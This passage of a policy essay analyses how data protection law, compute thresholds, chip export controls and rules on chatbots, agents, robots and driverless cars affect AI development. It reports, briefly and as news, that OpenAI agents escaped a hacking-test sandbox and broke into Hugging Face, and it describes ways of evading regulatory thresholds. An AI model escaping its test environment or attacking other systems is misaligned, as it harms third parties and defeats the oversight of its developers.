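The argument for the controls is that they delayed the spread of encryption. Diffie and Landau wanted the rules relaxed further, and their employer, the computer company Sun Microsystems, had an interest in freer exports. Even so, they conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. When academics began publishing on encryption in the 1970s, the government found it could not control their work, but it could discourage companies from putting encryption into ordinary products. In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications.

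The amount of encrypted traffic probably mattered more to the NSA than the strength of any one key. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When only a few are encrypted, it can pick those out as interesting, but when many are, even weakly, it cannot sort them and runs out of storage. By this reasoning, the 40-bit limit was a real concession to industry, even though the keys were easy to break.

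It is less clear how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was difficult to add to communication systems and brought little benefit until almost everyone had it, so it would have spread slowly anyway. GAO did not assess the security concerns behind the policy, and much of the evidence on what the NSA learned remains secret. The controls were most effective when the United States accounted for about half the world economy and had few foreign rivals. They weakened as programmers abroad learned to write the same software. That problem matters less for physical goods, such as the AI chips whose export the United States now restricts.

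The export rules did not change which methods the industry preferred. Companies had adopted RSA and DES before the government offered its alternatives, and strong public encryption spread quickly once the limits ended. An AI law with a measurable threshold would probably also lead companies to release weakened versions, perhaps a chatbot with fewer abilities for one country, before it changed the kind of system that developers wanted to build. Judging by Clipper, the effect of lighter rules for systems that people can oversee more easily would depend on who benefits from the oversight. Escrow served the police against the customer's interests, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may want a complete record of what the agent did.

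## Data protection, training thresholds and chip controls: what has already shifted in AI

Three kinds of rule already raise the cost of building AI models. The European Union's data protection law makes personal data more expensive to use, training-compute thresholds add duties to the largest training runs, and American export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. The best evidence that such a rule changed what developers build comes from data protection, because economists can compare more and less affected companies before and after a known date. The evidence on chip controls is mostly Chinese engineers' accounts of their own designs, and there is hardly any on thresholds. All three rules treat a chatbot and an agent alike if they run on the same model, so this evidence can help show whether costs redirect AI research, but not whether rules about text push companies towards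 agents.

### Data-saving AI in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. The company must state its purpose in advance and collect no more data than that purpose requires. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A hospital that collected scans to treat its patients cannot simply pass them to a company that wants to train a diagnostic model.

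Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, tested whether the GDPR changed the kind of AI that companies invent. They sorted AI patent applications filed between 2010 and 2021, from 57 countries and 76 industries, by how much data the method needs. Martin and von Grafenstein describe the categories in their 2026 review, *Innovation and the GDPR*. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from many examples, counts as data-intensive. Data-saving methods include rules that programmers write by hand, Bayesian methods (which update a prior estimate as evidence arrives), transfer learning (which reuses a model trained on one task for another) and synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones).

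The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so comparing European companies with the rest would have missed part of its effect. Frey and colleagues therefore compared applicants by exposure to EU markets. In earlier work on company performance, which Frey and Presidente described on VoxEU, exposure meant the share of output sold to those markets. On that measure, a Korean company that sells mostly in the EU is more exposed than one that sells mostly at home.

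After the GDPR, applicants more exposed to it filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, and EU-based companies accounted for most of the shift. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post, quotes the paper's figures for EU-based applicants, a rise of 1.6 percentage points in data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 in data-intensive ones. Martin and von Grafenstein give the same numbers as percentages, along with a 1.1% fall in EU companies' total AI patenting. The unit makes little difference to the conclusion. If 40 of every 100 AI patents were data-intensive (an invented figure), a fall of 1.5 percentage points would leave 38.5 and a fall of 1.5% would leave 39.4.

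Over the same decade, AI research worldwide moved strongly from data-saving to data-intensive methods. So the GDPR seems to have slowed this shift slightly among European companies. American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving patents.

The patents also mostly predate large language models, since they stop in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. The data-intensive and data-saving categories no longer separate AI systems cleanly. A developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text, which is data-intensive, then adapts it to a particular job with a few examples, which is transfer learning and counts as data-saving. It may add synthetic data as well. A European bank that adapts an American language model would look like a data-saving inventor, although it depends on a model trained on vast amounts of data.

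### Studies that found no shift

*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with patents from Canada and Israel for 2011 to 2021. It found no statistically significant effect on total AI patenting and no significant move to data-saving methods. With only five countries, an effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect. The comparison also understates any effect, because Canadian and Israeli companies that serve European customers have to follow the GDPR too. The result is reason to doubt that the law changed much, but it is compatible with the small shift that Frey and colleagues report.

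*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) concludes that the GDPR did not suppress innovation. Its GDPR test covers patents for computer security and cryptography, which companies use to protect data, but not patents for AI methods. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, applications in these fields grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the US. Counting only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, a rough sign of quality, growth was faster in the EU, at 70.9% against 44.2%.

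They also built an artificial comparison for the EU, weighted 70% United States and 30% Japan to match the EU's record before 2018. Afterwards the EU's figure for these patents was 4.6 percentage points below the comparison. But when they ran the same test on eleven other countries, two fell further below their comparisons, so the gap could easily be chance. In any case, a rise in security patents may be a response to the law, which requires companies to secure the data they hold.

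A separate part of their paper does count core AI patents. EU applications in 2021 were 97.9% above their 2016–20 average, compared with 78.6% for the United States. The GDPR therefore did not stop European AI research, but these totals don't show whether research methods changed. Tomić and Dragičević also report that Elon Musk named the GDPR as the reason his social network, X, restricts AI training data in the EU, and that Meta and Apple made similar complaints about releasing AI products there. If the companies are right, the law has affected which countries get a product more than what kind of AI companies develop.

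### Why a charge on data moved so little

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones, leaving out multinationals. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than would be expected from the American companies' records. They held about 12% less data per unit of computing. Their use of the cloud was still growing, but more slowly.

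The fall in computing matters for steering because it suggests that companies do not readily replace data with computing power when data becomes more expensive. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.32 to 0.44, well below 1, which makes them complements. A company that keeps fewer customer records has fewer to analyse, so it also needs less computing. A charge on one input therefore reduces the use of both, and gives companies only a weak push towards methods that need less data.

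They also estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22%. Data account for 23% of these companies' combined spending on data and computing, so the cost of the two together rose by 3.9%. Total production costs rose by 0.62% for software companies and 0.08% for manufacturers. Data's small share of total costs may help explain why AI patents shifted by only a point or two. Fuel is a large part of the cost of running a car, and carmakers in the study by Aghion and colleagues filed about 10% more clean patents when fuel prices were 10% higher.

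Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 22% estimate because it assumes that the GDPR made storing data more expensive relative to computing, when the law covers every kind of processing, including computing. They also find it odd that storage fell most among manufacturers, by 40%, since manufacturers probably hold less personal data than service companies do. They prefer the explanation that investment in AI took off in the United States from 2018 and stagnated in Europe, which would have made American cloud use grow faster with or without the GDPR. Their objection is strong against the exact figures but weaker against the finding that storage and computing move together, which Demirer and colleagues estimate from differences in cloud prices.

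Martin and von Grafenstein think companies hold back because they believe some uses of data are forbidden or are unsure whether they are allowed. Surveys by Bitkom, a German digital industry association, fit that view. In 2024, 52% of companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% two years earlier. These answers are better evidence of frustration than of lost inventions.

### Safer improvements and fewer drug trials

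The GDPR may have had more effect on how adventurous companies are than on which technology they use. ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* reports that, in a representative survey of German companies, 35% said the GDPR had made innovation harder and 5% said it had made it easier. From 2018 to 2020, affected companies earned more from improvements to existing products and less from products that were new to the market. Among those the law had hampered, the share of turnover from improvements rose by 0.9 percentage points and the share from new products fell by 0.6.

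ZEW's explanation is that companies had to rework existing products to comply, which improved them a little but left less time and money for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the improvements gave customers little beyond compliance. The same pattern in AI would favour established systems over new paradigms, because a developer that has to spend its engineers' time making a chatbot lawful will probably improve that chatbot rather than build a new kind of system.

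A few companies seem to have gained from the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of large American financial companies in which those with more European business invested more in AI five years after the law. The GDPR had forced them to put their records in order, and AI needs orderly records. But the study covers only 11 companies, all of them rich.

The largest effects appear in medicine, where research depends on patients' records. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* summarises work by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, which found that drug companies that had done more of their research in Europe before 2018 ran about 18% fewer mid-stage trials afterwards. These companies also worked more with existing partners and less with new ones, which shut out young companies.

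*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) tracked the world's biggest research spenders in drugs and biotechnology from 2013 to 2023. Strict privacy laws arrived at different times in the EU, South Korea and Japan, so Koski could compare companies before and after each one. By the fourth year, affected companies were spending about 39% less on research, while industries that use little personal data had no comparable fall. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with the industry totals Koski also reports. Between 2010 and 2022, drug research spending grew by 68% in Europe and 85% in the United States, which leaves Europe only about 9% below where it would have been had it grown at the American rate. Smaller companies cut back most, and an average that weights all companies equally can fall much further than total spending.

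Both medical studies concern how much research companies do, and where and with whom they do it. Neither compares two methods of finding a drug. Across the GDPR research, the evidence that innovation decreased is stronger than the evidence that it changed in kind.

### Lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, such as additions and multiplications. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A fast AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁵ in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in about four months.

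The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's frontier AI law now uses the same threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and none above 10²⁶ at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The EU threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for leading systems at about six months. The paper also cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶.

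Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to build a more capable model without crossing a line.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model | Extra training of about 15% brings a small but detectable gain | Probably |
| Distillation and other reuse of an existing model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Unclear if the first model is itself below the line |
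| Expansion: enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% less training compute | Not if both models stay below the line |
| More inference compute | 100–1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training | No |

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company might use distillation to avoid the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The company would train a model above the threshold and never sell it in Europe, then use it to train a model that is nearly as capable with fewer operations, and sell that one there. Fenwick doubts that this would work, because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model as high-impact from benchmarks and other indicators. The Act's preamble counts the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data toward the threshold.

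Inference is harder to bring under a threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb:

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and lets it use 10,000 times the usual inference compute on each task, the second term is 10^2.8, or about 630. The model should perform like one trained with more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations, although its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain point.

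None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a duty to inference. Ord explains that lawmakers would struggle to add one because a training threshold identifies a dangerous model, whereas an inference threshold would depend on how much computing each user chose to spend. The same model might therefore be under the threshold at one time and over it at another.

### Did the lines cause the turn to reasoning models?

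The EU AI Act's threshold counts training compute and ignores inference, which should push developers towards models that use more compute when answering. Almost the only evidence that it did is that OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the Act.

OpenAI gained nothing under EU law by keeping new models small, because the original GPT-4 was already above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The Act's duties on models above that threshold did not apply until August 2025. In the United States, the 10²⁶ threshold triggered only a duty to report, and developers kept making reasoning models after the president revoked it.

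Using more inference compute to avoid compliance costs is also expensive. Suppose an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent to produce and compliance costs $20 million a year (invented figures). With 100 times the inference compute, each answer costs 10 cents, so the extra computing costs $20 million after about 200 million answers. A chatbot that gives ten billion answers a year would reach that point in about a week. A specialised product with few users might save money this way, but the companies that led the shift to reasoning models have enormous numbers of users.

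Ord's explanation does not involve regulation. Employees at leading laboratories had reported that training models much larger than GPT-4 brought only modest gains, possibly because good training data was running out. Meanwhile, o1's scores on a hard mathematics test kept rising as OpenAI gave it more inference compute. Developers therefore had a commercial reason to change course whether or not governments tracked training compute.

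If developers were avoiding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, models should cluster just below it, as Japanese cars did just above the weight steps. Epoch AI names two models trained with slightly less than that, Yi Lightning, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Two models are too few to show clustering, and Meta seems unlikely to have been avoiding the threshold. Three months after Llama 3 70B, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

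A small cluster would be hard to see anyway, because outsiders have to estimate training compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers two methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's size. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how far they can differ. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours of training. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips could have performed at most 10²⁵ operations, right on the line. The second method multiplies the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that are active at each step by the number of words or word fragments in the training text, and then by six. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the first figure. The estimates differ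 because chips rarely run at full speed, but an outsider who knows only one set of numbers could put the model on either side of a cluster.

### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with each other quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded much as software companies had under the encryption rules, by selling China a modified version of its best chip. This version, the H800, calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. In October 2023 the United States restricted the H800 too.

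DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model is a "mixture of experts", which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, which cuts the computing required. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company worked around the H800's slower links. It fitted each server with eight fast network cards and arranged the model so that it needs experts on at most four servers for each word. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

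These accounts are good evidence that the controls influenced details of the design, since the engineers name the restricted part and describe how they worked around it. They are weaker evidence that the controls caused the overall approach. Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and the French company Mistral released a popular one in 2023 without facing export controls. DeepSeek's other well-known efficiency method, which compresses what the model keeps in memory as it reads, began with a young researcher's personal curiosity, according to the same interview with Liang. Companies with unrestricted chips also try to limit traffic between servers, because it is slow for everyone.

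Training was getting cheaper everywhere anyway. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve. At that rate, the cost would have fallen to about an eleventh in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. A cheap Chinese model at the end of 2024 was therefore roughly what should have been expected without the controls.

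Distillation is another rival explanation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. An unnamed American official told Reuters (November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that this was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation may itself be partly a response to the controls, because a company short of chips has more reason to train on the outputs of another company's model. But American developers also commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

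Chip controls do not seem to have changed what Chinese developers want to build. If they had, developers would probably keep training runs small even when they could get more chips. But in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute, and said it planned to use more. It treated efficiency as a way to cope with scarcity. Chinese companies also continued to build language models, reasoning models and agents, as their American competitors did.

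Chinese developers have been unable to import the best Nvidia chips but able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

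The rule is a better test of whether scarcity redirects research than the earlier controls were, because it closes a loophole in them on a known date and doesn't affect American developers. If scarcity does redirect research, Chinese companies should increase their publication of compute-saving methods more than American companies do after that date. Moonshot forecasts only that its work will take longer. That would match the findings on the GDPR, where the loss of research is easier to detect than any change in its direction.

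## Which AI rules fall on text, on actions and on machines

Rules on text and on actions, unlike rules on data, training compute and chips, can make a chatbot more expensive than an agent that runs on the same model. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the political scientist Amy Zegart explains that policymakers worry about a language model's content but about an agent's authority, meaning what it may do and who supervises it. The laws in force in December 2026 only partly follow that division. Lawmakers have written many new rules for chatbots, most of them cheap to follow. Robots and driverless cars fall under older and stricter safety laws. Agents have few rules of their own, but most of the chatbot rules and nearly all of the general law on harm apply to them too.

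### Rules on text

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains its main rules on output. A company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark the text, images, audio and video its system generates so that software can recognise them. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The fine for breaking them is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Complying costs much less, since the notice is a line on the screen. Marks in text are hard to make durable, though, because a user can remove most of them by rewriting a few sentences.

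The EU also amended the Act in 2026. The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Violating the ban carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These fines penalize output heavily, but they apply to a kind of image generator that few large companies want to sell.

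American states have passed many narrow AI laws. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, counts over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted almost 150. More than half the states now restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign media, and nearly all ban sexual deepfakes. These laws mostly burden the people who make or spread such media rather than chatbot developers.

Laws on companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner would, do burden the developer. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. In September 2026 the state added SB 1119, which requires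 independent child-safety audits. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 lets harmed children or their parents sue, while the other AI and privacy bills of that session leave enforcement to public officials. These costs are serious for a company whose product is an AI friend for teenagers. A company with a general chatbot can bear them more easily, and SB 243 exempts bots that only do customer service.

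In the United States, free-speech law also limits the costs that regulation can impose on AI-generated text. LawAI reports that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws might suppress parody and satire. There is no comparable defence for emptying a bank account through an AI agent.

China's rules are the most demanding. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies offering generated content to the public to respect "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least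 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have had to label generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Outside China, companies can generally launch a chatbot without prior approval and are answerable to regulators afterwards.

### Lawsuits over conversations

The largest potential costs of text come from ordinary courts. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants damages, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. It would be $1 million if the court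 counted a hundred misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted a million users who relied on them.

Private plaintiffs are suing too. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads negligence and strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a cluster of cases over whether ChatGPT has inflamed real-world violence. OpenAI says it has improved the model's responses to users in distress.

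Strict liability applies to products, so these cases depend partly on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on either point.

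Defamation claims have been harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because the host had suffered no damage.

The expected cost of a harmful answer is more uncertain than it is high. LawAI points out that psychological harm is difficult to trace to a chatbot when many other things affect a person's mental health. Someone who loses money because an agent made a wrong transfer can show the court a bank statement. An agent's mistakes may lead to payouts more often because they are easier to prove.

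### What reaches an agent

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not mention AI agents, but its definition of an AI system includes them. As Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, the definition covers systems whose outputs, including decisions, can influence "physical or virtual environments". A company cannot escape the Act by replacing a system that writes with one that acts. An agent that emails or talks to people must disclose that it is an AI, as a chatbot must.

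The Act's heavier duties depend on what the system is used for. The Act classes AI as high-risk in eight fields, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The developer then has to manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 per system and add as much as 17% to development costs. These requirements apply to an agent that screens job applicants and to a chatbot that ranks them, but not to an agent that books flights.

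The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties in these fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the Article 50 transparency duties in place, Mills reports. For those 16 months, EU law imposes costs on text while its main protection against harmful decisions does not yet apply. This is the closest EU law comes to the feared tilt, but it is temporary, and the transparency duties cost less to meet than the high-risk ones. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to build a hiring agent would also expect to sell it well after 2027, when the high-risk duties will apply.

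Yew and colleagues study how companies might follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. When the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, some seed producers instead altered crops with radiation and chemicals. This produced similar crops that the rules did not cover, so the legal definition favoured one method over another. Yew and colleagues describe an AI equivalent called a "human veneer", a person who nominally makes the decision so that the system no longer looks autonomous. On paper, this makes an agent closer to an adviser.

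American state laws on the most capable models address actions, but only extreme ones. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including through a model that carries out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. LawAI describes New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, as largely similar. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. An agent can therefore steal passwords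 or delete another company's files without its developer having to tell the state.

Europe's rules may reach further. Developers who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, agreed to assess the risk of losing control of a model and to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within days.

Other laws restrict particular actions. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists several that Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. Employers may not rely on AI alone to discipline or dismiss a worker, and lawyers may not hand core legal work over to it entirely. These rules favour chatbots over agents. A chatbot can draft a dismissal letter for a manager to consider, but an agent that sends the letter by itself exposes the employer to a penalty.

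General liability law covers much of what AI-specific rules leave out. Since January 2026 a California statute, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Most states have also adopted a 1999 model law on electronic transactions that recognises contracts made by automated systems, even if no person knew about them at the time. Someone who gives an agent a credit card can't get out of a bad purchase merely because nobody reviewed it. Criminal law is harder to apply. The federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and it is hard to argue that a company intended a break-in it did not know about.

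### California's suit over the break-in

The best test of whether AI systems that take actions escape legal costs is a case where no AI-specific law applied. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

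On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that collected press reports of the suit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the state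 also seeks civil penalties, which under the unfair competition law can reach $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

No court has ruled on the claims, but the break-in has already caused OpenAI expense and delay. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened its own investigation, a coalition of states wrote a joint letter, and OpenAI said it would slow model development while it rebuilt its research and training systems. The slowdown may hurt OpenAI more than any fine because the company is racing its competitors.

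So agents do carry legal costs. The suit is weaker evidence about the choice between selling chatbots and selling agents, because OpenAI had not sold these agents. The state objects to how the company tested its models and to what it told the public about safety. A company that sold only a chatbot but tested the model's hacking ability in the same way would face much the same claims. The suit therefore raises the cost of developing very capable models more than the cost of an agent that books hotels.

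It also resembles Florida's suit over ChatGPT's conversations, even though one concerns actions and the other words. Both states allege public nuisance and misleading business practices, and both want OpenAI's profits. Under these broad laws, a developer pays for bad conduct whatever form the harm takes, which is close to the even-handed liability that Gans found preferable to a tax on known harms. However, the cost comes late and its size is unknown, so a start-up with little money may ignore it.

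New rules on actions may follow. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A developer planning an agent today would be unwise to assume it will still be lightly regulated when it goes on sale.

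### Machines pay before they reach the market

A company that puts AI into a machine usually has to show that the machine is safe before selling it. In Europe, a robot maker assesses the hazards, designs against them, documents the result and puts the CE mark on the product. The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from January 2027 and adds requirements for AI. An independent body must examine a machine if its safety functions rely on software that changes its behaviour by learning. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, let a supervisor remotely receive information from them and stop them or move them to a safe position. Europe has no equivalent rule requiring the developer of an AI purchasing agent to provide a remote stop button.

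The 2026 amendments simplified this regime. The AI Act originally applied its high-risk duties to AI safety components in machinery, so manufacturers would have had to meet two sets of requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendments moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which excludes it from the Act's technical obligations. Cars and aircraft were in Section B from the start. Robot makers therefore avoided the cost of meeting those obligations but still have to pay to comply with the machinery rules. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), until official European standards appear, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science, which leaves them unsure what will be enough.

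The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It is voluntary, but buyers and insurers commonly expect robots to meet it. It suits an arm bolted to a factory floor better than a humanoid, which may fall on someone when an emergency stop cuts its power. American rules are lighter before sale. A maker of warehouse robots needs no federal approval to sell them, though employers must keep workplaces safe and the maker can face strict liability for a defect.

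Driverless cars face more delay. The EU's first rules for approving fully automated cars, adopted in 2022, allowed at most 1,500 of each type a year. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and it can withdraw them. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, the driverless subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators and prosecutors accused the company of giving them incomplete accounts, which led to about $2 million in fines. General Motors had put over $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had set Cruise back by more than a year while its competitors kept driving.

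Better simulators may not shorten the wait by much. In the Stanford interview, Zegart imagines a car that learns to drive in a simulated city where wet roads are less slippery than real ones. It passes its safety test in the same simulation, then drives too fast in real rain. Fei-Fei Li says regulators must keep requiring field tests until better measures exist.

Product liability in Europe is also about to become stricter for software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its producer liable without proof of carelessness. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It clearly covers a robot that breaks someone's arm, and probably an agent that deletes a family's photographs. It does not cover purely financial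 loss, such as when an agent buys the wrong shares. Its preamble excludes mere information, and lawyers will argue over whether the directive covers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

The table summarises the main costs as they stood in early December 2026.

| Paradigm | What triggers the cost | Main duties | Penalty | Delay before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Generating content or talking to people | Notices and marking in the EU; safeguards for companion chatbots in some US states; content tests and labels in China | EU: €15m or 3% of turnover. California companion law: at least $1,000 per violation. Damages | Usually none; registration in China |
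| Agent | Talking to people; use in a listed field; extreme harm | The chat duties; human review in fields such as dismissal; EU high-risk duties from December 2027; safety frameworks for the largest developers | EU: €15m or 3%. SB 53: up to $1m per violation. Damages | Usually none; independent or internal checks for EU high-risk uses later |
| Robot | Sale of a machine | Hazard assessment, documentation, sometimes an independent examination | National fines, withdrawal from sale, strict liability | Assessment before sale in the EU; little in the US |
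| Driverless car | Use on public roads | Type approval or permits, crash reports | Fines, recall, loss of permit, damages | Often years of staged testing |

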